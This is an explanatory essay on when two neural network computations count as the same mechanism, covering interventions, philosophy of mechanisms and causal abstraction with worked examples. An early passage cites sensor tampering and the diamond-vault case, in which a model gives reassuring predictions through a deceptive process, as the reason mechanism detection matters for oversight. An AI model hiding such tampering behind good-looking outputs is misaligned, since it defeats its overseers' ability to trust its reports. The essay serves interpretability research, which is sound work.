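# What makes two neural network computations the same or different mechanism

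## What does it mean to ask whether two computations are the same mechanism?

In the study of neural networks, a mechanism is the organised set of parts and operations that produces a stated behaviour. Two networks can give the same outputs for the same inputs while their parts perform different operations, and one network can produce the same output for two inputs in different ways. Deciding whether such cases involve one mechanism or two is a problem of individuation, which means saying what counts as a single mechanism and when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Philosophers of science met this problem in biology, and it has since become a practical one in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

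The problem matters for overseeing AI systems because a good-looking answer may come from an honest or a deceptive process, and the answer alone may not show which. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that predicts reassuring sensor readings, either because all is well or because someone has tampered with the sensors.

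### Networks, behaviour and mechanism

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another using layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Language models also have larger components, such as the attention heads that move information between positions in a text, but the same terms apply to them.

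A network's behaviour is its mapping from inputs to outputs on a stated set of inputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from input to output, written in terms of variables such as "the remainder" or "the larger number", with no mention of neurons. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation (some of its components and the connections between them) that reproduces a behaviour.

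Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, follow the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. All three matter, so the same parts arranged differently may perform a different function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat a circuit as one way of describing a mechanism, so two circuits could describe the same mechanism.

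Writing a language model as a single enormous mathematical function would describe it accurately but would not help explain why it does what it does in a particular context, as Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024). Researchers want to find the few parts and steps that matter. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva divide this work into two phases, first finding a minimal part of the network responsible for a behaviour and then explaining each component in it in a way people can follow. Two people may disagree about sameness at either phase, because they may pick out different parts, or pick out the same parts and explain them differently.

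### Two ways to tell whether two bits are equal

A very small example shows most of the difficulty. A network receives two bits, *x* and *y*, and must output 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. Two hidden neurons are enough, and they can compute the answer in more than one way.

The match network has a neuron for each way the two bits can be equal. One computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The other computes max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*), which is 1 only when both are 0. The network outputs their sum. The mismatch network has a neuron for each way the bits can differ, max(0, *x* − *y*) and max(0, *y* − *x*), and outputs 1 minus their sum.

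| Input (*x*, *y*) | Match network: hidden neurons | Output | Mismatch network: hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The output columns match on every row, but the hidden columns differ. If identical behaviour were enough to make two computations the same mechanism, these would count as one, even though one network detects agreement and the other detects disagreement and then subtracts it.

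Testing more than four inputs would expose the difference between these two networks, because on the input (0.5, 0.5) the match network outputs 0 and the mismatch network outputs 1. But more testing does not fix the criterion in general. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, gives the example of the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points of a network with the smallest total edge weight. An efficient algorithm solves it quickly, while a brute-force search takes absurdly long. The two agree on every input, yet hardly anyone would call them the same algorithm. The problem is worse for trained networks, because testers see only a sample of their behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that of two models with identical input–output behaviour, one may rely on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

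Requiring two networks to have identical weights is too strict a test of whether they share a mechanism, because it counts different ways of writing down the same network as different mechanisms. If we swap the two hidden neurons of the match network, along with their weights, so that the "both 0" neuron comes first, only the order of the weights changes. If we double the weights and bias going into one neuron and halve the weight coming out of it, the neuron's activation doubles but the network's output stays the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys changes of this sort, which mathematicians call symmetries because they leave the function intact. For a layer with *d* hidden neurons, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts *d*! orderings (more than 3.6 million when *d* is 10), plus a free scaling factor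 for every neuron. Reordering works whatever activation function the neurons use, while rescaling needs one like ReLU and fails for some older alternatives.

### Reaching inside: interventions

The match network differs from its mismatch twin, but not from its own reordered copy, in how its parts contribute to the output. We can test this with interventions. An intervention overrides how a variable gets its value, for instance by fixing it, and lets the rest of the system run as usual. The match and mismatch networks give the same outputs when intact, but they make different errors under intervention. If we fix the "both 1" neuron of the match network at zero, the network outputs 0 for (1, 1) and so misses a match. If we fix either hidden neuron of the mismatch network at zero, the network wrongly classifies one of the unequal pairs as equal.

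Setting a neuron to zero can be arbitrary, and in a large network it may push the computation into a state that never occurs in normal running. An interchange intervention disrupts the network less, because it sets an internal variable to the value that variable takes on another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which normally yields "Berlin", but replace one component's activation with the stored one from the France run. If the output changes to "Paris", that component carries information about the country, and the model uses it to produce the answer. A probe, which is a separate classifier trained to read information off the activations, could show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

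The same operation distinguishes the two small networks. Suppose the match network runs on (1, 1), but its "both 1" neuron is set to 0, the value it has on (0, 0). Both hidden neurons are then 0, as they are when the bits differ, so the output is 0 even though the bits are equal in both inputs. In the mismatch network, copying activations between (0, 0) and (1, 1) has no effect, because the hidden neurons have the same values on both inputs. This difference does not depend on how neurons are paired across the two networks. Reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change it either, since the copied value comes from the same network and is already on the right scale. Interventions thus give a test that is stricter than comparing outputs but less strict than comparing weights, and formal causal models make that test exact.

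### Three questions that sound alike

Asking whether two computations are the same mechanism can mean several things, and the distinction between types and tokens helps to separate them. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* introduces the distinction by counting words. A note that contains "remember" once and "homework" three times has four words if we count tokens and two if we count types. For computations, a token is a particular run, or a particular network's process, and a type is a kind to which several tokens may belong. Two runs are always two tokens, so a dispute over whether they are the same is about whether they belong to the same type.

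One question is whether two networks share a mechanism. It applies to the match and mismatch networks, and to two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The two computations use separate sets of weights, so comparing them requires some correspondence between the parts of one network and the parts of the other.

We can also ask whether a single network uses the same mechanism on two inputs. The match network outputs 1 on both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but through a different hidden neuron each time. That could be one mechanism with two branches, or two mechanisms with the same output. The question doesn't arise for the mismatch network, because its hidden layer is in the same state both times. The central example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally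 represents) is a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. On most inputs, it predicts that a diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will still be there. On a new input, it may predict the same picture because somebody will have interfered with the cameras. Comparing weights was far too strict a criterion between networks, but within one network it is far too lax to help, because the weights trivially match.

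Whether two descriptions pick out the same mechanism is a separate question. The match network checks for two ones, checks for two zeros, and reports if it finds either. It also counts the ones and reports whether the count differs from one, since the sum going into one hidden neuron is the count minus one, and the sum going into the other is the same number with its sign reversed. Both descriptions are true of a single run of a single network, so there is no second process to compare.

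Other explanations of the same network compete. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when two bits differ. Two candidate algorithms with different intermediate steps both fitted it perfectly under the standard test, which uses interchange interventions. The network also contained 85 different circuits that each reproduced its behaviour without error.

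Mixing these questions up leads to bad inferences. Finding two circuits in a network does not show that the network uses two mechanisms, because both circuits may be partial descriptions of one process. A single algorithm that correctly describes a network on every input may still have branches, and an overseer may care very much which one ran.

### The choice of grain

Descriptions of a system differ in grain, which is how finely they divide it into parts, states and operations, and a range of grains lies between "same outputs" and "same weights". The match network, its reordered copy, its rescaled copy and the mismatch network are four tokens. We can correctly count them as one type by their behaviour on the four pairs of bits, two types by which cases their hidden neurons respond to, or four types by their exact weights.

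Researchers similarly disagree about how finely to describe a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that some look for it in single neurons, some in features (patterns of activation that stand for a concept), some in circuits, and some in the path that a network's whole state follows over time. The meaning of the word "mechanism" is also unsettled. Saphra and Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), record an older use of it for the internal implementation of an algorithm, alongside the causal sense that gave mechanistic interpretability its name.

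Computer scientists have looked for a single right level of detail at which to compare programs, with discouraging results. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A modern version repeatedly takes the remainder after division. Starting from 48 and 18, it gets 12, then 6, then 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version is closer to repeated subtraction, and gets 30, then 12, then 6. They think people can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. But if both are written for a very simple machine that represents each number as a row of strokes, the difference disappears, because the natural way for such a machine to divide is to subtract repeatedly. So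 a lower-level description can erase a distinction that was clear at a higher level.

They also describe chains of programs in which each differs from the last by a trivial change, yet the two ends are clearly different algorithms. This is a problem for any strict notion of sameness, because if each program is the same as the next, the first must be the same as the last. Yanofsky, who defines a strict notion of sameness for a limited class of programs in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same "is really a subjective decision". Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance between programs that compute the same function, measured by how complicated a general-purpose rewriting rule must be to turn one into the other. The definition is precise, but he proves that no program can estimate the distance even roughly for functions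 with infinitely many inputs, so it cannot serve as a practical test.

People choose the grain of a comparison to suit their purpose. An engineer who wants to compress a network needs different distinctions from an auditor who wants to know why it gave an answer. But "subjective" is probably too strong a word, because once they have chosen the grain, the answer no longer depends on them. Anyone who describes the two bit-comparing networks by what their hidden neurons respond to will find that copying an activation from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1) can change one network's output but never the other's.

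## How do philosophers of science decide when two mechanisms are of one kind?

Biologists group mechanisms into kinds whenever they say that two species sense light in the same way or that two patients have the same disease. Philosophers of science ask what justifies these groupings, and how much they depend on facts about the world rather than on the purposes of the people who make them. If purposes determine the level of detail at which mechanisms are compared, and facts determine the rest, it should be possible to say exactly where purposes affect the grouping.

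### A mechanism is always a mechanism of something

Much of the recent discussion starts from a definition that Machamer, Darden and Craver gave in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000). A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to end conditions. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. The organisation includes the spacing of the cells, which must be close enough together for the molecules to diffuse across the gap. The definition by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka apply to neural networks, differs from this one mainly in wording.

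Machamer and colleagues also distinguish mechanisms by their entities and activities, their start and finish conditions, and their functional roles. Activities can differ in rate, duration, energy requirements and many other respects. These criteria identify where mechanisms can differ, but not how large a difference must be to make them two kinds. For example, hardly anyone would put two hearts in different kinds because they beat at slightly different rates.

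The definition also ties every mechanism to a phenomenon it produces, and what is relevant to that phenomenon determines the mechanism's boundaries (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015). The heart, for example, helps deliver oxygen to the body and also makes the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope. The valves contribute to both, but red blood cells contribute only to oxygen delivery. So whether we count one mechanism here or two depends on which phenomena we want to explain.

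How we describe a phenomenon also affects which mechanisms we group together. If we describe it as moving blood round a body, a fish's heart and a human heart both do it. If we describe it as sending blood separately to the lungs and to the rest of the body, only the human heart does. But the description alone can't settle whether two mechanisms are of one kind, because they may produce the same phenomenon by different means.

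### Where convention comes in

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects how the world is organised, so that what we learn from some members lets us predict others. But members of a biological kind often vary. Richard Boyd's influential answer was that a natural kind is a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies this view to medicine, arguing that a disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment go together because of an underlying mechanism.

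Boyd's theory suggests that we should split a supposed kind if it turns out to have two mechanisms, and lump two supposed kinds together if they turn out to share a mechanism. Memory is the standard example of splitting. To relieve a patient's life-threatening epilepsy, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards the patient, known as H. M., could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Neuroscientists concluded from cases like his that memory for facts and events (declarative memory) and memory for skills (procedural memory) depend on different brain structures, and they stopped treating memory as a single kind.

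The inference needs care even before we ask what makes mechanisms the same. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, compares the memory case with the neuroscientist Ramachandran's argument that the self is an illusion. The arguments look alike, but they involve different relations between a kind and what realises it, and only one of those relations supports splitting the kind. The inference can also fail because damage that removes one ability and spares another may only separate two components of a single mechanism. For example, a car can lose its brakes while its engine keeps running, which shows that the brakes and engine are separate parts, but not that there are two kinds of car.

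A deeper problem is that lumping and splitting kinds by mechanism gives purely objective kinds only if there is a purely objective way to decide when mechanisms are of the same kind. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that we can't decide this without bringing in convention, and that human interests enter at several points. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, set out his argument in detail.

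Whether two cases are of one kind depends partly on which mechanism we use to define the kind. People can acquire HIV through sex or shared syringes, but the infection then produces its symptoms through the same process in the body. In late syphilis, the same original infection can lead to different processes and symptoms. We therefore classify cases differently depending on whether we sort them by how they began or by what is now happening in the body. Someone who wants to prevent infections has reason to sort by how they began, while someone who wants to treat patients has reason to sort by the current process.

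Once we have settled which mechanisms to compare, we must still decide when two of them are of the same type. Any two will differ if we describe them in enough detail, and very different ones will match if we describe them abstractly enough. Craver argues that we can't solve this by counting only the differences that affect what the mechanism does, because any detectable difference has some causal effect. We could ignore small effects, but whether an effect is too small to matter depends on what we care about.

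We also can't avoid the choice by always using the finest description. Onishi and Serpico cite the philosopher Benjamin Jantzen's point that generalising within a kind becomes trivial if its members must match in every causal detail, because we would learn about one member only what we already knew about its exact duplicates.

Deciding where a mechanism's boundaries lie raises the same issue, including for circuits that share parts. Many things influence how a heart beats, including nerves, hormones and the supply of oxygen. For Craver, which of these we should treat as components and which as background depends on what we are trying to explain. He still concludes that convention is involved "partly but ineliminably", so much also depends on the facts.

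The problem remains in Muhammad Ali Khalidi's more formal account of causes, in which natural kinds are the highly connected nodes in causal networks. We can draw these networks as graphs with arrows from causes to effects, but Onishi and Serpico reply that the same facts allow several graphs. Suppose property *Q*₁ produces *P* whenever either *Q*₂ or *Q*₃ is also present. We could draw a single node for "*Q*₁ with *Q*₂ or *Q*₃", or one node for "*Q*₁ with *Q*₂" and another for "*Q*₁ with *Q*₃". We could also treat *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ as background conditions. The graphs contain the same information but have different numbers of nodes and arrows, so we can't determine how many kinds there are from the graph.

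Onishi and Serpico use gold as an example. An atom of gold has atomic number 79 and one of several possible masses, and its behavior also depends on conditions such as temperature. The rules for drawing causal graphs don't determine whether these conditions belong inside the node for gold. Onishi and Serpico think algorithms that extract coarse causal variables from fine-grained data might ease the problem, but they point out that someone still has to choose the algorithm and its settings. A causal model can make a comparison exact once we have its variables, but choosing them is a separate task.

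### Which parts belong?

Craver's argument is about classifying mechanisms, but describing even one raises a related difficulty. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have named the standards a good description must meet without saying what meeting them involves. She considers a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches it at the other. In the textbook account, the arriving molecules bind to channels in the cell's membrane, and the channels open and let sodium in. The resulting change in voltage opens more channels further along, so the change travels down the cell. At the far end, calcium enters and small packets of neurotransmitter empty into the space outside.

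She then gives rival descriptions that are accurate but bad. Suppose the membrane always vibrates slightly when neurotransmitter arrives, with no effect on what follows. We could correctly report that neurotransmitter arrives, the membrane vibrates, calcium enters and the cell releases neurotransmitter, but this would put a side effect in place of a cause. We could also cut the cell into four chunks from end to end and say that each chunk changes the state of the next. Or we could describe every atom. All these descriptions link the input to the output through organised parts that change in regular ways, so requiring only this would not exclude any of them.

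The choice of parts can determine whether two mechanisms count as the same. Two cells that use entirely different molecules have the same mechanism if we describe each cell as four chunks that affect one another in turn, but no two cells have the same mechanism if we describe them atom by atom.

Franklin-Hall asks how mechanists can rule out the bad descriptions. To exclude the vibration, they need an account of causation. Some borrow James Woodward's, on which causes are, roughly, the things we could manipulate to change their effects. She finds this reasonable but thinks these mechanists have then added little of their own. Others say that causes are activities, such as binding or pushing, but decline to say what activities have in common, so they can only object that competent scientists don't count the vibration as an activity.

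The chunks of cell, which she calls quarter-neurons, are harder to exclude. Craver has proposed that real components have stable properties, that we can detect them by independent methods, and that we can manipulate them to affect other things. Quarter-neurons meet all three conditions. If mechanists demanded the most stable parts available, they would have to give every explanation in terms of basic physics. Biologists, for example, would have to give up proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

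Craver's more sophisticated proposal is the mutual manipulability test. A part is a component of the mechanism for some behaviour if changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does. Franklin-Hall takes the second condition to mean that the part responds when we trigger the behaviour with its usual inputs. Ion channels meet both conditions for neurotransmitter release. If we block enough of them, the cell stops releasing neurotransmitter, and if we stimulate the cell, they open.

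The test gives sensible answers in many cases. Stimulating the cell affects the membrane's vibration, but stopping the vibration would not affect neurotransmitter release, so the vibration is not a component. The test also excludes a person's heart from the mechanism for recalling a word, but for the opposite reason. Stopping the heart would end the recall, but asking someone to recall a word need not change how the heart beats.

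Quarter-neurons, however, pass the mutual manipulability test in both directions. Damaging one can stop the cell from releasing neurotransmitter, and stimulating the cell changes the state of every quarter. They pass because each quarter contains channels that pass, and a chunk of tissue can inherit relevance from its contents. Mutual manipulability therefore helps decide what material is involved in a behaviour, but not how to divide that material into parts.

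Franklin-Hall's objection to the standard for levels follows from this. Mechanists often say that an explanation should describe parts one level below the behaviour it explains, so an explanation of a nerve cell's behaviour should describe its ion channels rather than its atoms. Franklin-Hall replies that we can't identify the parts one level down until we know what counts as a part. She also asks why an explanation should stop at the channels if looking inside the cell improved it.

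The mechanist's best reply is probably to add a condition on what counts as a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Herbert Simon's idea that the components of a system interact more strongly within themselves than with each other. A cut through the middle of a nerve fibre crosses continuous membrane and fluid, and the interactions across the cut are much like those on either side. An ion channel, by contrast, is a protein structure bound together far more tightly than it is bound to its surroundings. This gives us a factual reason, independent of what textbooks say, to count channels, rather than quarter-neurons, as parts.

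Requiring that a mechanism's parts hold together still leaves several ways to divide it, because atoms, proteins and whole cells all meet that requirement. A strict version could also exclude too much, because some biochemical mechanisms have short-lived parts that we could not take out and study elsewhere. Mechanists accept that levels exist only within a mechanism for a given phenomenon, not across nature as a whole. Franklin-Hall agrees that levels are relative to a behaviour, and adds that we have to pick out the behaviour. She thinks her objections show that the mechanists' account is unfinished rather than false.

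### The same job done by different machinery

Philosophers of mind have a longer-running version of this dispute. They call a kind multiply realised when different physical arrangements can produce it. Hilary Putnam's well-known example was that a human and an octopus can both be hungry, though their brains are very different. If he was right, two creatures can be in the same psychological state without being in the same kind of brain state.

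William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that such examples describe psychological states and brains at different grains. The examples describe hunger coarsely, as whatever makes an animal look for food, and brains finely. If we described hunger as finely as brains, including what sets it off and which foods satisfy it, human and octopus hunger would differ too. If we described brains more coarsely, human and octopus brains might match. Neuroscientists often describe brains this way, since they identify the same brain areas in different people and species. One psychological kind may therefore seem to correspond to many neural kinds because we describe the two at different grains.

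Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro asked which physical differences make two systems different realisations of the same function. In Shapiro's example, two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations, because colour plays no part in removing corks. A single-lever corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are better candidates, because they pull the cork out differently. Two systems with the same function count as a case of multiple realisation only if they differ in how they perform it, and by more than members of one physical kind ordinarily do. Many supposed cases fail this requirement.

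Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, defends multiple realisation against these critics. He compares the physiology of early vision across species and argues that different physical mechanisms converge on the same functional properties, at more than one level. He also denies that these matches depend on coarse categories invented for the purpose. This seems the right kind of evidence, because a vague enough description can always produce a match, so a match means more if researchers already had independent reasons to use the shared category.

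The two sides agree on more than it may seem. Bechtel and Mundale object to describing function coarsely and machinery finely without saying so, but someone who states the level of detail used for each can still claim that two systems share a function and differ in machinery. The two sides still disagree about how often that claim is true and interesting, and research on real animals can help answer that question.

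### Does a fixed purpose settle the answer?

In computer science, Blass and colleagues also think that judgements about algorithms vary with purpose. They consider this a more important source of variation than the reasonable disagreement between people that raised their doubts about Euclid's method. Suppose one program turns an input into a long text, and another processes that text. We can store the whole text and then process it, or store none of it and rerun the first program whenever the second needs another character. Storing the text is faster, but recomputing it takes much less memory. A programmer whose computer has very little memory has to treat these as different algorithms, while one with plenty of time and memory may see the choice as a detail.

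The same can happen with boundaries. Leslie Lamport proved that two ways of dividing one algorithm into processes were equivalent. Gurevich and Huggins (1998), in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*, responded that the observer decides which equivalence is correct. A proof that two descriptions are equivalent in a stated sense can't show that this is the sense we need.

So far, this allows objective answers if we first say what the comparison is for. But the chains of trivial changes that Blass and colleagues describe remain a problem even for one person with one purpose.

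One of these chains comes from sorting exam papers. Blass divides the papers into small piles, sorts each pile by inserting one paper at a time into its place, and then merges the sorted piles in pairs. This would be merge sort if every pile contained one paper, and insertion sort, which most people consider a different algorithm, if all the papers were in one pile. Making the piles slightly larger seems a trivial change, but repeating it enough times turns merge sort into insertion sort.

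The trouble arises because we ask whether each difference is small enough to ignore, and small differences add up. It disappears if we name a feature and call two procedures the same when they share it. For example, we could classify sorting procedures by how their running time grows with the number of papers, *N*. The time grows roughly in proportion to *N* log *N* if we keep the size of the piles fixed as *N* grows, but in proportion to *N*² if we keep the number of piles fixed. This criterion separates the two families even if we can change the pile size gradually for any particular set of exams.

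But wanting to sort papers quickly does not by itself determine that criterion. A teacher with sixty papers may care a great deal about desk space and may not care how the method would perform on a million papers. Reasonable people may therefore share a purpose and still disagree about whether two methods are the same. Once we state a criterion precisely, the answer no longer depends on us, though we may not know it.

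Verdicts can depend on our purposes without being arbitrary. Someone who groups infections by how patients acquired them can still be wrong about how a particular patient was infected. Nor does choosing a purpose entitle us to group a system's states however we like. Some philosophers have argued that such freedom would let almost any object count as performing almost any computation. Franklin-Hall (2015) also argues that people with quite different aims often end up with the same categories, because many properties cluster together. If she is right, a category that serves many purposes has a better claim to be natural than one that serves a single purpose, even though both depend on what someone wants.

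Onishi and Serpico give a related warning against treating all interest-relative categories as equally natural just because each rests on some real causal feature. There are many such features, and most of them aren't useful.

Failing to state the criterion also makes disagreements harder to resolve, as a current debate about memory shows. Some philosophers hold that remembering the past and imagining the future are the same kind of process, and others deny it. *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis* suggests that this is probably several debates, because people who sort kinds in different ways may reach different positions. Both sides could then accept every finding about the brain and still disagree. To make progress, they would have to say what they mean by "the same kind" and then argue about whether that is the right meaning to use.

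## When does causal abstraction say that two networks run the same computation?

Causal abstraction compares a detailed system, such as a network, with a simpler one, such as an algorithm, by intervening on their parts. The network runs the algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects, and two networks run the same computation if both run the same algorithm. This gives us a stated feature that two procedures either share or lack, which we needed because a chain of trivial changes can connect one sorting method to another. But someone still has to choose the algorithm and decide which interventions match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out the definitions with an example small enough to check by hand.

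### The algorithm and the rule for comparing it

The example comes from a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match. They match if the objects are identical within both pairs or different within both pairs. For example, two circles match two squares, and a circle and a square match a star and a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it.

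Four bits, *A*₁ to *A*₄, stand for the objects. The obvious algorithm, M, sets a variable *B*₁ to 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and to 0 if they differ. It sets *B*₂ in the same way from *A*₃ and *A*₄. The output *C* is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

Written this way, M is a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that computes it from others. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the remaining variables in order. For example, if the inputs are (1, 1, 1, 0), then *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 0 and *C* is 0. To intervene, we replace one or more functions. A hard intervention replaces a function with a constant, for example by fixing *B*₁ at 0 whatever the inputs are.

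Now take a detailed model L and a simpler model H. To compare them we need two maps. The first, τ, takes a complete state of L to a complete state of H. The second, ω, takes an intervention on L to an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention *i* in an agreed set,

τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H_ω(*i*)).

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it, and translate the state it ends in. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model, and run that model. Both routes must lead to the same state. Choosing an input is itself an intervention, so the rule requires the models' outputs to match, and it also requires the models to respond in the same way when we change their internal states.

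Exact transformation is a very general relation, and a stricter version called constructive abstraction suits networks better. For H to be a constructive abstraction of L, each variable of H must also have its own group of variables in L, with no overlap between groups, and each group must have its own map from its values to those of the H variable. L may have variables that belong to no group. These maps determine ω, because fixing a whole group at values that map to 0 counts as fixing the H variable at 0.

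### A network that runs the algorithm

The example network, N, has four inputs, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output. The first layer computes

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

The first two neurons add up to the size of the difference within the first pair, which we can call *p*. The other two add up to the difference within the second pair, *q*. The second layer computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output neuron adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and replaces a negative result with zero:

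*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

A *y* of zero means that the pairs match, and a positive *y* means that they don't.

| Input | First layer | Second layer | *y* | N's answer | M's *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | match | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no match | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | match | 0, 0, 1 |

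The article prints the last two weights as +0.99. With that sign, *y* would be 1.98 on (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper on the theory, gives the formula for a larger version of the network, and the sign there is negative.

If the inputs are bits, the network would work without those two weights, since |*p* − *q*| alone is zero exactly when the pairs match. The weights matter when the inputs can be other numbers. In (3, 0, 1, 0), the numbers in both pairs differ, but by 3 in the first and 1 in the second, so |*p* − *q*| is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative, which gives the right answer.

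To show that N runs M, we match *B*₁ with the first two neurons of the first layer and *B*₂ with the other two. Each *B* is 1 if its two neurons have equal values and 0 if they don't. We match *C* with the output and leave the second layer unmatched.

We can now try an interchange intervention. The base input, whose run we alter, is (1, 1, 1, 0), and both N and M output "no match" for it. The source input, which supplies the replacement value, is (1, 0, 1, 0). In M, we copy *B*₁ from the source, which changes it from 1 to 0. *B*₂ is already 0, so *C* becomes 1. In N, we copy the first two neurons, which change from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Now *p* and *q* are both 1, *y* is 0, and the network outputs "match". The output has changed as the algorithm predicts, even though the first pair in the base input is equal.

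For this network we don't have to try every case. The second layer depends on the first only through *p* and *q*. When the inputs are bits, *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1, whichever inputs the copied values came from. If they are equal, *y* is 0, and if they differ, *y* is 0.01. M compares *B*₁ and *B*₂ in the same way, so every interchange intervention gives matching results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks their larger version, in which the objects are three shapes. The code covers 81 inputs, 81² interventions that copy from one source, and 81³ that copy from two.

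The match holds only for hidden states that some input produces. For any input, at least one neuron in each pair is zero, so the values (1, 1) never occur. If we forced the first pair to (1, 1), the rule would set *B*₁ to "equal", but the network would treat the values as a difference of 2. With an equal second pair, it would output 0.02, which means "no match". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the map undefined for values that no input produces, so the claim that N runs M doesn't cover what N does in those states.

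They also prove that we can break down any constructive abstraction into three operations: ignoring variables, merging variables, and merging values. To get from N to M, we ignore the second layer, merge the first-layer neurons into pairs, and merge (1, 0) with (0, 1) as "different". N represents which bit in a pair is larger, but M does not. Each operation involves a choice about how much detail to keep, but the decomposition doesn't determine when to stop. Starting from a causal model of bubble sort, which repeatedly compares and swaps neighbouring items, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ignore the comparisons, merge the successive versions of the list, then keep only the final one. The remaining model relates a list to its sorted version, and it would describe merge sort equally well.

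### One algorithm or two?

A second circuit, M*, solves the same task. It has a variable *D*₁ that checks whether the first pair is equal, just as *B*₁ does. But *D*₂ computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and the output *C* copies *D*₂, so nothing uses *D*₁.

M and M* give the same output on all sixteen inputs but respond differently to interventions. With the same base and source inputs as before, copying *B*₁ changes the output of M from 0 to 1, while copying *D*₁ leaves the output of M* at 0. No other way of matching the variables works either. M* has only two intermediate variables, so *B*₁ and *B*₂ would need one each, and one of them would be matched with *D*₁. Changing either *B* always changes the output of M, but changing *D*₁ never changes the output of M*. So M is not a constructive abstraction of M*.

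It becomes one if we may first recode the variables of M*. We keep *D*₁ as the new *B*₁, and set the new *B*₂ to 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. We can still work out whether the second pair is equal if we know whether the first pair is equal and whether the two pairs match, meaning that both are equal or both are unequal. For example, if the first pair is unequal and the pairs match, the second pair must be unequal too.

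| *D*₁ (first pair equal?) | *D*₂ (pairs match?) | New *B*₁ | New *B*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

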